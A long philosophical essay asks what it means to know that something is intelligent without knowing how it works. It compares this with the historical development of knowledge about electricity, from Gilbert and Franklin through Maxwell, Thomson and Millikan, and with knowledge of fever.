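# Knowing that something is intelligent without knowing how it works, compared with knowing what electricity is

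## The question and where the comparison with electricity comes from

People often judge that a person, an animal or a machine is intelligent without any idea of what goes on inside it. For example, someone who has watched a chess champion win for years will bet on her against almost anyone, but he cannot predict her next move. If a friend asks how she finds her moves, he can only answer that she is very good at chess, which the friend already knew. He knows nothing about her brain that he does not know about any other brain. What, then, does he know about her?

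The question belongs to epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge. He surely knows something about her intelligence, since he keeps winning his bets. But it would be odd to say he knows what her intelligence is, when he could not explain it, repair it or build another one.

### Yudkowsky's comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared knowing that something is intelligent without knowing how it works to people's earlier knowledge of electricity. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, he wrote that intelligence is "as real as electricity", but more powerful, more dangerous and somewhat harder to build a generator for.

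Yudkowsky infers that intelligence is real from its effects. The brain is about three pounds of wet grey tissue, and nothing in its appearance suggests power; Aristotle thought that it cooled the blood. The ancestors of human beings had no claws, armour or venom, so an observer who ranked animals by their weapons would have overlooked them. Yet their descendants eradicated smallpox, built aeroplanes and walked on the Moon. Something made this possible, even though nobody could explain how it worked. Yudkowsky grants that scientists still don't agree on the explanation, but he denies that this counts against the reality of intelligence, because ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about a person's state of mind, not about the phenomenon.

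Yudkowsky makes the point at more length in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007), which criticizes vitalism, the doctrine that living things move and grow because a special vital force runs through them. The physicist Lord Kelvin held that the influence of life on matter lay "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Kelvin did hedge with "hitherto", as one reader of the essay pointed out, but Yudkowsky still seems right about the general error. Muscles contracted by chemistry in Kelvin's day as they do now, and working out that chemistry changed only what biologists knew.

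This point is sound but fairly modest, since it places the ignorance in the knower and leaves open whether anyone can remove it. In *Ignorance, Error, and Mystery*, the philosopher Colin McGinn also places ignorance in the knower, but he is much more pessimistic. He argues that things have explanations, but that we may never know some of them, because what we can know depends on the evidence we can get and on our intellectual powers. An unsolved murder, for example, had a murderer even if every trace of him has gone. Yudkowsky thinks that people who understood intelligence deeply enough could create and shape it. That may be so, but it does not follow from the remark about maps.

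The footprints on the Moon also don't show whether intelligence is one thing. Yudkowsky writes of "one trick" behind vaccines, aeroplanes, wheat and fire. Someone could accept every item on his list and still hold that several separate abilities produced them, such as memory, language, imitation and patience, and that "intelligence" is a convenient name for the group. People once had the same doubt about electricity, and had to find out whether lightning and the spark from rubbed amber were the same sort of thing.

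The comparison is older than Yudkowsky's essay. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists who had begun to test schoolchildren were repeatedly asked to define intelligence before they measured it. William Stern, the German psychologist who introduced the intelligence quotient in 1912, pointed out that physicists had measured electric currents long before they understood well what currents were. Stern was defending the practice of measuring intelligence, whereas Yudkowsky is defending the claim that intelligence is a real power, and a critic could accept either defence without the other. Stern's defence did not satisfy a 1915 reviewer of his book *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence*, who complained that Stern focused his criticism on the literature of testing and did not go far enough in asking whether the testers' concept of intelligence was valid.

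### The complaint against it

The opposing complaint is that we can say what electricity is: charges, the particles that carry them, and fields that obey known equations. "Intelligence", on this view, is a vague word with no model behind it. The 2012 essay *The Futility of Intelligence* made this criticism by applying Yudkowsky's own test for empty explanations to the word.

Some people who measure intelligence have criticized the word just as harshly. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who spent his career on mental tests, urged his colleagues to drop "intelligence" from scientific use at once (Jensen, 1994). He wrote that psychologists had tried for nearly a century to agree on its meaning and had failed. He likened it to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off.

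Phlogiston is an awkward precedent for anyone who argues from effects. The chemists were right that something made wood burn, and right that their ignorance of how it worked was no reason to doubt it existed. But they were wrong to call it phlogiston, because burning things take up oxygen and phlogiston doesn't exist. Real effects guarantee that there is some cause, but not that the word people have for it fits. "Intelligence" could turn out to be like "electricity" in this respect, like "phlogiston", or (this seems at least as likely) like neither.

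### Four ways of knowing what something is

Part of the trouble is that "we know what electricity is" can mean that we can identify it, predict its effects, measure it and state its laws, or say what it consists of. People have often had one or two of these abilities without the rest. With fever, for example, physicians acquired the four at quite different times over many centuries.

A parent can detect a fever by feeling a child's forehead, without any theory of fever, using only a rough sense of how warm a child should feel. One reader who replied to *The Futility of Intelligence* gave another example. A pre-modern smelter could describe iron ore only as a rock with a certain look that yields iron when treated in a certain way. This description doesn't explain why the rock yields iron, but it let him find the right rocks. The reader thought that "intelligence", used properly, is the same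 kind of name as "iron ore" was for the smelter. The weakness of such knowledge is that it may group different kinds of things together. A parent cannot tell by touch whether a child has a fever or heatstroke, which physicians now regard as a different condition with a different treatment.

People can also predict how something will behave without knowing how it works. Greek physicians knew that some fevers return every other day and that others leave two clear days between attacks, so they could tell a patient when to expect the next one. By the later seventeenth century, European physicians also knew that the bark of the cinchona tree would often stop these fevers. Both groups could make these predictions even though nobody had yet seen the parasite responsible.

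The thermometer let doctors measure fever. In 1868 the German physician Carl Wunderlich published a study of temperature readings from many thousands of patients, which showed that particular diseases have characteristic temperature curves over days and weeks. Doctors could now define fever as a temperature above a stated figure, measured in a stated way. Psychologists call this an operational definition, which Jensen (1971) explains as one that specifies the conditions and operations by which one can identify, quantify or measure an attribute. He held that scientists needed an operational definition of intelligence before they could properly study it.

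A test score does not settle whether the test measures one thing. According to Times Higher Education's *Clever measures*, Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who built the first widely used intelligence scale, did not really believe in the concept of intelligence. He regarded it as a more or less arbitrary average of many abilities that testers should measure separately. On that view, a test score is like a price index, which can be useful and repeatable without measuring any single thing.

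Knowledge of what fever consists of came last. In 1880 Alphonse Laveran, a French army doctor, saw living parasites in the blood of malaria patients. A few years later the Italian physician Camillo Golgi found that the attacks of fever coincide with a new generation of parasites bursting out of the red blood cells. In one common form of malaria this happens about every forty-eight hours, which explained the every-other-day rule that physicians had used for some two thousand years without knowing why it held.

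Strictly speaking, the parasite causes the fever but is not the fever itself. Physiologists found that chemical signals from the immune system lead the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, to hold the body at a higher temperature than usual. A patient shivers at the start of a fever, although he is already warm, because he is still colder than this new target temperature. In heatstroke, the target stays the same but the body fails to keep to it. Here the last kind of knowledge corrected the first, by showing that people who felt a forehead for fever had been treating two conditions as one.

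The four do not form a ranking in which each includes those below it. Meteorologists know that weather consists of air, water and heat moving under familiar physical laws, but they still cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month. The man who watches the chess champion has only one crude prediction, but it may be more reliable than theirs.

### The terms of the question

He relies on behavioural recognition, which means he judges that a system is intelligent from what it does, without any account of its inner workings. To him the champion is a black box, because he observes only her inputs (the positions on the board) and her outputs (her moves).

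A mechanistic account must explain what she does by her parts, what each part does and how they are organised. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine someone who knows from dissection that the hand contains muscles but has no idea why muscles move. This person has a correct list of parts but no mechanism. Decomposition here means dividing a system into parts that work together to produce its behaviour. Sawing a watch in half doesn't count, because the halves don't show how the watch keeps time.

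A mathematical account is a definition or law that relates measurable quantities, and it need not mention parts at all. Chess has a well-known one. Under the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, each player has a number that depends only on results against other rated players. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, her expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

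E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. The formula includes nothing about memory, calculation or brains, and it applies equally to people and programs. A spectator might say "she is very good", but the formula gives a number that the results of a series of games can show to be wrong.

The term most likely to mislead is reduction. To reduce a phenomenon is to show that it consists in, or follows from, something more basic. Decomposition is one way to do this, and Golgi's work on malaria is a fair example, since it traced a pattern of fever to what parasites do inside blood cells. But reduction need not mean division into parts. Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Kepler had a regularity and no satisfactory reason for it. Isaac Newton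 derived it from his laws of motion and gravity, and for a circular orbit the derivation takes two lines. The Sun's pull on the planet has to equal the force that keeps a body of mass m moving in a circle of radius r with period T:

GMm/r² = 4π²mr/T², and therefore T² = (4π²/GM) r³,

where M is the mass of the Sun and G is the constant of gravitation. Kepler's law follows from something more general, which is what a reduction requires, and Newton did not have to take a planet apart to get there. The planet's mass appears on both sides and cancels, so its inner make-up has no bearing on the result.

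The difference between finding the parts of intelligence and reducing it matters for the comparison with electricity, because the two are easy to confuse. Deriving intelligent behaviour from a more basic principle, as Newton derived Kepler's law, would be a reduction even if it didn't describe what is inside the chess champion's brain. But a complete list of her brain's parts might not be a reduction if nobody could show how those parts together produce good chess.

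A fuzzy concept has clear cases and borderline cases but no sharp boundary between them. "Intelligent" seems to be one, since a chess champion is intelligent, a stone is not, and people can argue for a long time about a honeybee. Fuzziness is different from ignorance, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a body temperature of 40 °C is a fever and one of 36.8 °C is not. At 37.7 °C, two physicians may disagree about whether to call it a fever even though they agree on the reading, the infection and everything the hypothalamus is doing. They could settle this by agreeing on where to draw the line, but not by running more tests on the patient.

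## How electricity came to be known

The history of electricity contains the same four kinds of knowledge as the history of fever, but they came in a less tidy order. Physicists learned what electric currents consist of around 1900. They arguably still don't know what electric charge consists of, though they do very well without knowing.

### Attraction, shocks and Franklin's fluid

Greek writers knew that rubbed amber picks up bits of chaff. In 1600 William Gilbert, an English physician, tested many other materials with a light needle that turned freely on a point. Rubbed glass, sulphur, sealing wax and various gems made the needle swing, so he named these materials "electrics", after the Greek word for amber. He also distinguished them from magnets, which need no rubbing and pull iron but not chaff. Gilbert could recognize electrics in the same way as the smelter recognized his materials,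 but with a large gap, because he denied that electrics ever repel anything.

In 1729 Stephen Gray, an English dyer, sent electrical attraction along several hundred feet of packthread. It reached the far end when he hung the line from silk threads, but not when he hung it from brass wire, so he learned that some materials carry electricity off and others don't. A few years later Charles Du Fay, in Paris, used a rubbed glass tube to repel a floating flake of gold leaf and then brought a piece of rubbed resin near it. He expected the resin to repel the gold too, but the resin attracted it. Du Fay concluded that there are two electricities, one of glass and one of resin, and that like kinds repel while unlike kinds attract. With this rule he could predict what two rubbed objects would do to each other, which Gilbert could not do.

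In the 1740s experimenters learned to store electricity in glass jars, which gave violent shocks. Benjamin Franklin stood two people on wax so that electricity could not leak to the floor. One rubbed a glass tube, and the other drew electricity from the tube with a knuckle. Each could then give a spark to a third person standing on the floor, but the spark between the two of them was stronger and left neither of them electrified. Franklin proposed that there is only one electrical fluid, of which everybody has a normal share. In his view, the first person had lost some of this fluid to the glass and the second had gained the same amount, which made the first "minus" and the second "plus".

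Franklin was right that the total amount of electric charge stays the same. Nobody has since found a process that changes it, and physicists now treat the conservation of charge as one of their best-tested laws. Franklin also proposed a test of whether lightning was electrical. In May 1752, French experimenters followed his instructions and drew sparks from an iron rod under a thundercloud, which showed that lightning was electrical.

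Benjamin Franklin had to guess which body had the surplus of electrical fluid, and he guessed that it was the rubbed glass. In a metal wire the moving particles are electrons, whose charge is negative on his convention, so they travel in the opposite direction to the current arrows on a circuit diagram. His wrong guess caused few problems, because negative charge leaving a body changes its total charge exactly as positive charge entering it would. Franklin's theory also didn't explain why two bodies that both lack fluid should repel each other. In 1759 the German physicist Franz Aepinus explained this by supposing that particles of ordinary matter repel one another, which many readers found hard to accept.

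### Laws without carriers

Franklin could track gains and losses of electricity, but he had no measurement of its force. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, a French military engineer, measured it in 1785. He hung a light horizontal arm from a fine wire, with a small charged ball at one end, and put a second ball with the same charge beside it. The repulsion turned the arm until the twist in the wire balanced it. Coulomb already knew that the wire resists in proportion to the angle of twist, so he could use the angle to measure the force. With the balls 36 degrees apart, the twist was 36 degrees. Bringing them to 18 degrees apart took 144 degrees of twist, so halving the distance quadrupled the force. His third reading fitted this rule less well. At 8.5 degrees apart, the rule predicts a twist of about 646 degrees, but he measured about 576.

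In modern form the law is

F = k q₁q₂ / r²,

where q₁ and q₂ are the two charges, r is the distance between them and k is a constant. Three readings, one of them about 11 per cent out, would be thin support for it. Much better evidence came from an experiment in which the right result is nothing at all. If the force falls off exactly as the square of the distance, then a metal ball that touches the inside of a charged hollow sphere should keep no charge. With any other power of the distance it would keep some. Henry Cavendish, an English chemist and physicist, had tried this in the 1770s without publishing it, and had found that the exponent could not differ from 2 by more than about a fiftieth. A century later James Clerk Maxwell and Donald MacAlister repeated the test at Cambridge and reduced the possible difference to 1 part in 21,600.

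Coulomb believed, with Du Fay, that there were two electrical fluids. His law gave him no support for this. Suppose that one body holds m units of positive fluid and n of negative, and another holds m′ and n′. If each pair of units attracts or repels with a force f, the total repulsion is

(mm′ + nn′ − mn′ − nm′) f = (m − n)(m′ − n′) f.

Only the surplus of one fluid over the other has any effect. A body with 5 units of positive fluid and 2 of negative would behave exactly like a body with 1,003 and 1,000, or like a body with 3 units of a single fluid. The same measurements fit all three descriptions, which makes this a case of underdetermination. Maxwell used this point against people who took the success of the mathematics as evidence that the fluids existed.

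A Leyden jar releases its charge in a single jolt. In 1800 Alessandro Volta, an Italian physicist, stacked discs of silver and zinc with brine-soaked card between them and got a current that kept flowing. Volta thought that contact between the two metals was enough to drive it. Later researchers traced the energy to chemical reactions in the stack, but people were using the device before they knew this. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted, a Danish physicist, noticed that a current turns a nearby compass needle, which let experimenters measure currents by how far the needle moved.

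Georg Ohm, a German schoolteacher, used such a needle to find how a current depends on its circuit. Volta's stack was too unsteady for him, so he drove the current with a loop of copper and bismuth, one junction in boiling water and the other in ice. Then he put copper wires of different lengths into the loop. The strength of the current followed the formula X = a/(b + x), where x is the length of the wire, a depends on the temperatures and b on the rest of the circuit. His book of 1827 generalised this into what physicists now write as

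V = IR,

where V is the voltage across a conductor, I the current through it and R its resistance. A 12-volt battery across a resistance of 6 ohms drives 2 amperes.

Ohm was wrong about what drives a current. He modelled current on heat flowing through a bar, and thought it was driven by differences in how densely electricity filled the wire. But a steady current leaves no surplus charge inside a uniform wire, and in 1849 the German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff showed that the driving quantity had to be electric potential. Ohm's equation survived this correction unchanged because it relates quantities he could measure. It describes the wire's behaviour mathematically without describing what happens inside, and engineers relied on it for decades before Thomson's work on the electron. The equation could not explain why copper obeys it and a spark in air does not.

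### One electricity or five

Ohm had produced his current with heat, Volta had used wet metals, and Coulomb had charged the balls in his experiment by friction. By 1832 experimenters could also get electricity from moving magnets and from fish such as the torpedo. It wasn't obvious that these sources all produced the same thing. Humphry Davy, the chemist who had trained Michael Faraday, suspected that the electricity of fish was of a peculiar kind. Another doubter held that friction electricity spreads over the surface of a metal while Volta's kind runs inside it. In 1833 Faraday tried to settle the matter in *Experimental Researches in Electricity* by comparing what electricity from each of the five sources could do: attract and repel, heat a wire, magnetise, decompose chemicals, shock an animal and make a spark.

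Friction electricity was the awkward case, because most experimenters could not get it to move a compass needle. Faraday suspected that they had used too little of it and let it pass too quickly. He charged fifteen glass jars with about forty turns of a large friction machine and discharged them through four feet of wet thread. The needle moved at once, in the same direction as it would with a current from Volta's apparatus. Some gaps remained, such as the fact that nobody had seen a spark from heated metals. Faraday replied that their electricity was of very low intensity, and that friction electricity at equally low intensity would fail to produce the same effects. He concluded that the five kinds "differ not in their character, but only in degree".

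Shared effects are suggestive, but heatstroke and fever share effects too. Faraday's next experiments seem much more convincing. He dipped a zinc wire and a platinum wire into very weak acid for eight beats of his watch, about three seconds, and found that they moved the needle as far as the jars did after thirty turns of the machine. Then he compared the two sources by a chemical effect, the brown spot of iodine that a current makes on treated paper. A current of the same strength, again for eight beats, made the same spot as thirty turns, and twenty-eight turns were too few. If the two sources had produced different things that shared some effects, there would have been no reason for both the magnetic and the chemical test to match eight beats with thirty turns.

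Faraday could make this argument without an opinion about what electricity is. He used "current" to mean "anything progressive", which might be one fluid, two fluids moving in opposite directions, or only vibrations. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a single power lies behind vaccines and aeroplanes would need roughly this kind of evidence.

### Maxwell's equations

Maxwell, a Scottish physicist, gathered the known laws into one theory between 1861 and 1873. Oliver Heaviside, an English telegraph engineer, later put them into the compact form that students now learn:

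∇·E = ρ/ε₀

∇·B = 0

∇×E = −∂B/∂t

∇×B = μ₀J + μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t

E and B are the electric and magnetic fields, ρ is the charge per unit volume, J is the current per unit area, and ε₀ and μ₀ are constants that physicists can measure in a laboratory. The symbol ∇· stands for how much a field spreads out from a point, and ∇× for how much it circulates around one. For charges at rest, the first equation is Coulomb's law in another form. The second means that there are no separate magnetic charges, and the third is Faraday's discovery that a changing magnetic field drives a current. The fourth describes Ørsted's effect, with a last term that Maxwell added.

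That term does a good deal of work. A circulating field never spreads out, so applying ∇· to the left side of the fourth equation gives zero. Applying it to the right side, and using the first equation, gives

∇·J + ∂ρ/∂t = 0.

Maxwell's equations imply that the charge in any region changes only by as much as flows in or out. This is Franklin's bookkeeping rule, now derived from more general laws, much as Kepler's law was derived from Newton's. Without the term Maxwell added, the equations would imply that charge can never build up anywhere, but it does build up whenever someone charges a Leyden jar.

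The equations also have solutions in which the fields travel through empty space as waves, at a speed of 1/√(μ₀ε₀). Earlier electrical measurements by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch implied a speed of about 310,000 kilometres per second. This was so close to the measured speed of light that Maxwell concluded light was such a wave. In the late 1880s the German physicist Heinrich Hertz used sparks to produce electromagnetic waves in his laboratory.

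Maxwell's equations do not depend on what carries the charge. In them, the charge density ρ is only a quantity with a value at each point. Maxwell was sceptical that charge came in particles. In 1873 he used the idea as a convenience for discussing chemical solutions, but he thought it extremely improbable that the final theory would keep it.

### The electron

The evidence for particles had come from those solutions. When a current passes through a solution of a silver salt, silver collects on one terminal in proportion to the charge that has passed. Faraday found that the same charge always releases chemically equivalent weights of different substances. *Atomicity in Electricity*, a textbook account, quotes his interpretation that, if one believes in atoms, equivalent atoms have equal quantities of electricity. Faraday distrusted talk of atoms, but the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney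 was less wary of it. In 1874 Stoney argued that electricity comes in natural units, and in 1891 he named the unit the "electron", before anyone had detected a particle that carried it.

The calculation is short. A circuit must deliver 96,485 coulombs to deposit one mole of silver, about 108 grams, from a solution in which each silver ion carries a single charge. A current of one ampere needs nearly 27 hours for it. A mole contains 6.022 × 10²³ ions, which is Avogadro's number, so the charge per ion is

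96,485 C ÷ (6.022 × 10²³) ≈ 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ C.

This is the size of the charge on one electron. An experimenter can get the first figure with scales, an ammeter and a clock. The second was the hard one, because in 1874 nobody had a good count of the atoms in a gram of anything. *Atomicity in Electricity* gives Stoney's estimate of the charge as 3 × 10⁻¹¹ in the older electrostatic units, against a later value of 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰, so he was too low by a factor of about sixteen. (Since 2019 the division has come out right by definition, because the international system of units fixes both Avogadro's number and the electron's charge exactly.)

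The result is also only an average. A village with 300 cars and 150 households averages two cars per household, but some households may have none. Physicists needed another method to show that every ion or electron carries the same charge.

Cathode rays stream from the negative terminal of a nearly empty glass tube. Most German physicists thought the rays were a process in the ether, the medium in which they believed light travelled, while others thought they were charged particles. In *Cathode Rays* (1897), J. J. Thomson preferred to work with the particle theory because it made definite predictions. It predicted that the rays would bend between two electrified plates, but Hertz had tried this and seen no deflection. At first Thomson saw none either. Then he found that the rays make the leftover gas conduct, so that charges gather on the plates and cancel the field between them. When he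 pumped out more of the gas, the rays bent, and he could detect the effect with only two volts between the plates.

This let him measure the particles without seeing one. An electric field F pushes a particle of charge e with a force Fe, and a magnetic field H pushes it with a force Hev, where v is its speed. Thomson adjusted the magnetic field until it bent the beam through the same angle θ as the electric field did. The two forces were then equal, so v = F/H. A particle of mass m that crosses plates of length l turns through an angle θ = Fel/(mv²), and therefore

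m/e = H²l/(Fθ).

Thomson could measure everything on the right-hand side. The ratio was about 10⁻⁷ in the units of the time, whether the tube held air, hydrogen or carbon dioxide. The smallest previously known ratio, that of the hydrogen ion, was about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times larger. Another method, which used the heat and charge the beam delivered to a target, gave between 0.3 and 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. Thomson thought this method was probably less accurate, though most of its results are closer to the modern value of 0.57 × 10⁻⁷.

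The small ratio could mean a small mass, a large charge or both. Thomson believed it was both, but his own later measurements showed that the charge was about the same as a hydrogen ion's. He also believed that all the chemical elements consist of these "corpuscles", but nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus. His value for the ratio held up, and in *On the Masses of the Ions in Gases at Low Pressures* (1899) he reported that Philipp Lenard and Walter Kaufmann had since obtained similar values. According to *Elements and Atoms*, other physicists also measured the ratio in 1897, and at least one announced it before he did.

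Robert Millikan, an American physicist, measured the charge on single drops of oil. He timed a drop as it fell through air, which gave him its size and so its weight w, and then timed it again as an electric field E pulled it upwards. The speed of such a small drop is proportional to the net force on it. If it falls at speed v₁ and rises at speed v₂, its charge is q = (w/E)(1 + v₂/v₁). Now and then a drop gained or lost some charge and its speed suddenly changed. In the results that Millikan published, the charges were always whole multiples of one amount, which he calculated in 1913 as 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, or about 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The historian Gerald Holton later found from the notebooks that Millikan had left out many drops, although he had claimed to report them all. The omissions damaged Millikan's reputation, but including the usable omitted drops barely changes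 the value.

### Did anyone reduce electricity to its parts?

The complaint against "intelligence" was that electricity has a model behind it and intelligence has none. For electric currents this is right. In 1900 Paul Drude, a German physicist, treated a metal as a framework of atoms with loose electrons moving about in it. A field E accelerates each electron at a rate eE/m until it collides with something, on average after a time τ, so the electrons drift along at a speed v = eEτ/m. With n electrons in each unit of volume, the current through a unit of area is

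J = nev = (ne²τ/m) E.

The bracket depends on the metal and its temperature, not on the field. Doubling the voltage therefore doubles the current, which is Ohm's law. Later physicists corrected Drude's idea of the collisions but kept the general form of his explanation. The explanation is mechanistic and covers things that V = IR does not. A hot wire resists more than a cold one because its atoms shake more and interrupt the electrons sooner. The explanation also covers how fast the electrons drift, which is less than a tenth of a millimetre per second in a copper wire that has a cross-section of one square millimetre and carries one ampere.

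Drude's explanation assumes that the electron has the charge e, and nobody has found parts inside the electron that could account for it. Physicists explain the proton's charge of +1 as the sum of the charges of its three quarks, which are +⅔, +⅔ and −⅓, but this only derives one charge from three others and doesn't explain what charge consists of.

Physicists know charge as a quantity that obeys certain laws. Faraday devised one of the best demonstrations that it is a quantity. He lowered charged objects into a metal pail and measured the electrical effect on the outside. The reading was the same wherever in the pail an object hung. With several objects inside, the reading was the sum of their charges, and with a piece of glass and the resin that had rubbed it, the reading was zero. Maxwell took such experiments to prove that charge can be added up and never appears from nowhere, but he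 warned his readers not to conclude too quickly that it was a substance. Bertrand Russell was blunter in 1923, writing that electricity is "a way in which things behave" and not a thing like St Paul's Cathedral.

One might object that physics has moved on since Russell. According to the electroweak theory of the 1960s, a particle's electric charge follows from two other quantities, its weak isospin T₃ and its hypercharge Y:

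Q = T₃ + Y/2.

This reduces charge to other quantities without breaking it into parts, because isospin and hypercharge are not pieces of an electron. Physicists know these quantities, too, by the equations they obey. Some philosophers think charge must be something apart from what charged things do, and Russell himself later held that physics leaves the inner character of matter unknown. If these philosophers are right, people still don't know the nature of electricity, and the contrast with intelligence is much weaker than the critic claims. If they are wrong, a set of laws can be all there is to know about a thing, so a missing list of parts doesn't by itself count against intelligence. Either way, the critic can still fairly object that Maxwell's equations are exact and nobody has shown that anything similar holds for intelligence.

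### One word for four quantities

The claim that physicists have explained "electricity" is ambiguous, because in everyday speech the word covers at least four things. Charge, measured in coulombs, is the quantity whose gains and losses Franklin tracked. Current, measured in amperes, is the charge that passes a point each second. Potential, measured in volts, is the energy each coulomb has because of its position, and differences in potential drive currents. Energy, measured in joules, is what householders pay for in their electricity bills.

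A far higher voltage can come with far less charge and energy. Someone who shuffles across a carpet may reach 10,000 volts, but he holds only about a millionth of a coulomb and a few thousandths of a joule. A 50 ampere-hour car battery supplies only 12 volts, but it can push 180,000 coulombs round a circuit and deliver about two million joules. Which of them has more electricity depends on which quantity is meant. In Franklin's sense, the battery has practically no surplus electricity, because its net charge is almost zero.

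Experimenters made these distinctions gradually, while finding the laws. Faraday already separated "quantity" from "intensity", though he admitted that he found intensity hard to define strictly. In one test he charged eight jars with thirty turns of the machine, then fifteen jars with the same number of turns. With fifteen jars, the intensity on his instrument was about half as great, but the compass needle swung exactly as far. Maxwell showed that charge could not be a form of energy, because charge gives energy only when multiplied by potential, and a factor is not the same kind of quantity as the product.

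So the physicists replaced the original question, "what is electricity?", with several better ones, and never really answered it. The question "what is intelligence?" may need to be replaced too. If so, arguing over whether one system has more intelligence than another could be as confused as arguing over whether the carpet or the battery has more electricity.

### Were the pioneers "profoundly wrong"?

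The American technology writer Kevin Kelly writes in *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, published in The Technium, that Newton, Franklin, Wheatstone, Faraday and Maxwell had a few correct ideas about what electricity is, but that their theories were otherwise "profoundly wrong". He expects current theories of intelligence to prove similarly wrong. In *The Sunday Morning Post*, Derek Thompson also describes Volta and the anatomist Luigi Galvani as "profoundly wrong". Galvani believed that dead frogs' legs twitched because of electricity inside the animal.

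Plenty of evidence supports Kelly. Franklin's fluid doesn't exist, and neither does the ether in which Maxwell's waves were supposed to travel. Charles Wheatstone, an English physicist, timed electricity in a wire in 1834 and got a speed about one and a half times that of light. But Kelly's list of errors mistakenly counts phlogiston as a theory of electricity.

His word "confident" doesn't really suit the people he names. Newton ended the second edition of his *Principia* with a guess about a subtle spirit that makes electric bodies attract and repel, but added that there were too few experiments to establish its laws. In 1834 Faraday told a student, Frederick Oldfield Ward, that experiment is "a great disturber of pre-formed theories", and that the more he thought about atoms, the less distinct his idea of them became. In a later part of his *Experimental Researches in Electricity* he wrote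 that finding the general laws of the electric forces was at least as important as knowing whether they reside in a fluid. His contemporaries often found his ideas vague, but the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz said in an 1881 lecture in Faraday's memory that Maxwell's mathematics had revealed how exact they were.

The pioneers' correct ideas about electricity include the conservation of charge, the inverse-square law, Ohm's law and Maxwell's equations, which fill most of an introductory course today. The pioneers were wrong mainly about what carries charge and what fills the space between charges, and for most of that time they had no experiment that could have settled either question. Galvani and Volta were both partly right. Nerves and muscles do produce electricity, and a voltage does appear between two different metals in contact.

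Kelly could fairly answer that this is hindsight, because people call an idea "established" only after it has survived. Some laws didn't survive. In 1846 Weber published a formula for the force between moving charges that covered nearly everything then known about currents and magnets, but physicists later dropped it in favour of Maxwell's fields. So a formula that fits the data may still fail. Still, the laws seem to have lasted much better than the explanations that came with them, which would suggest trusting careful measurements of intelligence more than anyone's account of what explains them.

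Kelly also claims that "theory lagged behind practice", and that people built motors from magnets and coiled wire without understanding why they worked. This was true for a while. Faraday made a wire spin round a magnet in 1821, about a year after Ørsted's discovery, when nobody had a settled theory of either effect. But The Technium dates this ignorance to a century ago, and by the 1920s engineers had had Maxwell's equations for some sixty years.

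With the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, practice lagged behind theory. Lord Kelvin, then William Thomson, had worked out in the 1850s that a signal's delay grows with the square of the cable's length, and he recommended weak currents and a very sensitive receiver. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, rejected the theory and applied about 2,000 volts to the cable in 1858. The cable, already in poor condition, failed within weeks. A better cable with Kelvin's receiver was carrying messages in 1866, thirty-one years before anyone measured the electron.

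## What the belief that something is intelligent predicts and explains

Engineers could use Ohm's law to calculate how many amperes to expect from a battery. Someone who believes only that a chess player is highly intelligent has no such equation and cannot even predict her next move. This raises the question of whether the belief predicts anything. Even if it does, it might not explain anything, just as the rule about every-other-day fevers, before Golgi, predicted when they would return but did not explain why.

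### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky raised this doubt about his own view, using the example of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion from 1985 to 2000. To guess Kasparov's next move, Yudkowsky can only look for the best move he can find. He would do the same for an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both players, even though he believes Kasparov is better. If that belief changes none of his guesses, it could be total ignorance that looks like knowledge.

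Yudkowsky answers that the belief is about how the game will end. Kasparov could win, Mr. G could win, or they could draw. Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov will probably win, and the better he thinks Kasparov is compared with Mr. G, the more confident he is. The prediction can fail because, although an enormous number of final positions are wins for Kasparov, an enormous number are not.

Ignoring draws, suppose that one observer gives Kasparov an 80 per cent chance of winning each game and another, who thinks the players are equal, gives him 50 per cent. If Kasparov wins eight games out of ten, that is about seven times as probable under the first estimate as under the second. If he wins only five, that is about nine times as probable under the second. A single loss would show very little, because the first observer expected him to lose one game in five. The observers can compare their estimates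 with the results without understanding any of the moves.

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he cannot predict which way the friend will go, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different.

This is an odd way to predict something, because the passenger can predict his destination but not which way he will go at any junction. An astronomer can predict where the planets will be by calculating their motion step by step from where they are now. Some processes allow a shortcut. If someone turns a coin over once a minute, starting from heads, we can know it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining a hundred turns. But that shortcut also works for the minutes in between, such as the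 thirty-seventh.

The passenger does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and can plan well enough to get him there. He can be confident of all this without knowing the name of a single street. But if the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the friend could drive just as skilfully to the wrong place. If someone had bribed Kasparov to lose, the prediction that he would win would fail even though his chess was as good as ever. A wrong result therefore counts against a player's ability only if the observer settled beforehand what the player was trying to do. Otherwise the observer could excuse any defeat by saying that the player wanted it. A chess player's goal is rarely in doubt, but the goal of an unfamiliar animal or machine may well be.

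### Surprising moves

An observer cannot foresee all the moves of a much stronger player. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains why with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always foresee Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves.

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky adds that the more a superior opponent's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. Professional Go players could have applied this reasoning in 2016, when they watched the program AlphaGo play the champion Lee Sedol. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, they expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early, so they thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. But AlphaGo aimed to win by any margin, however small, and it won the match four games to one.

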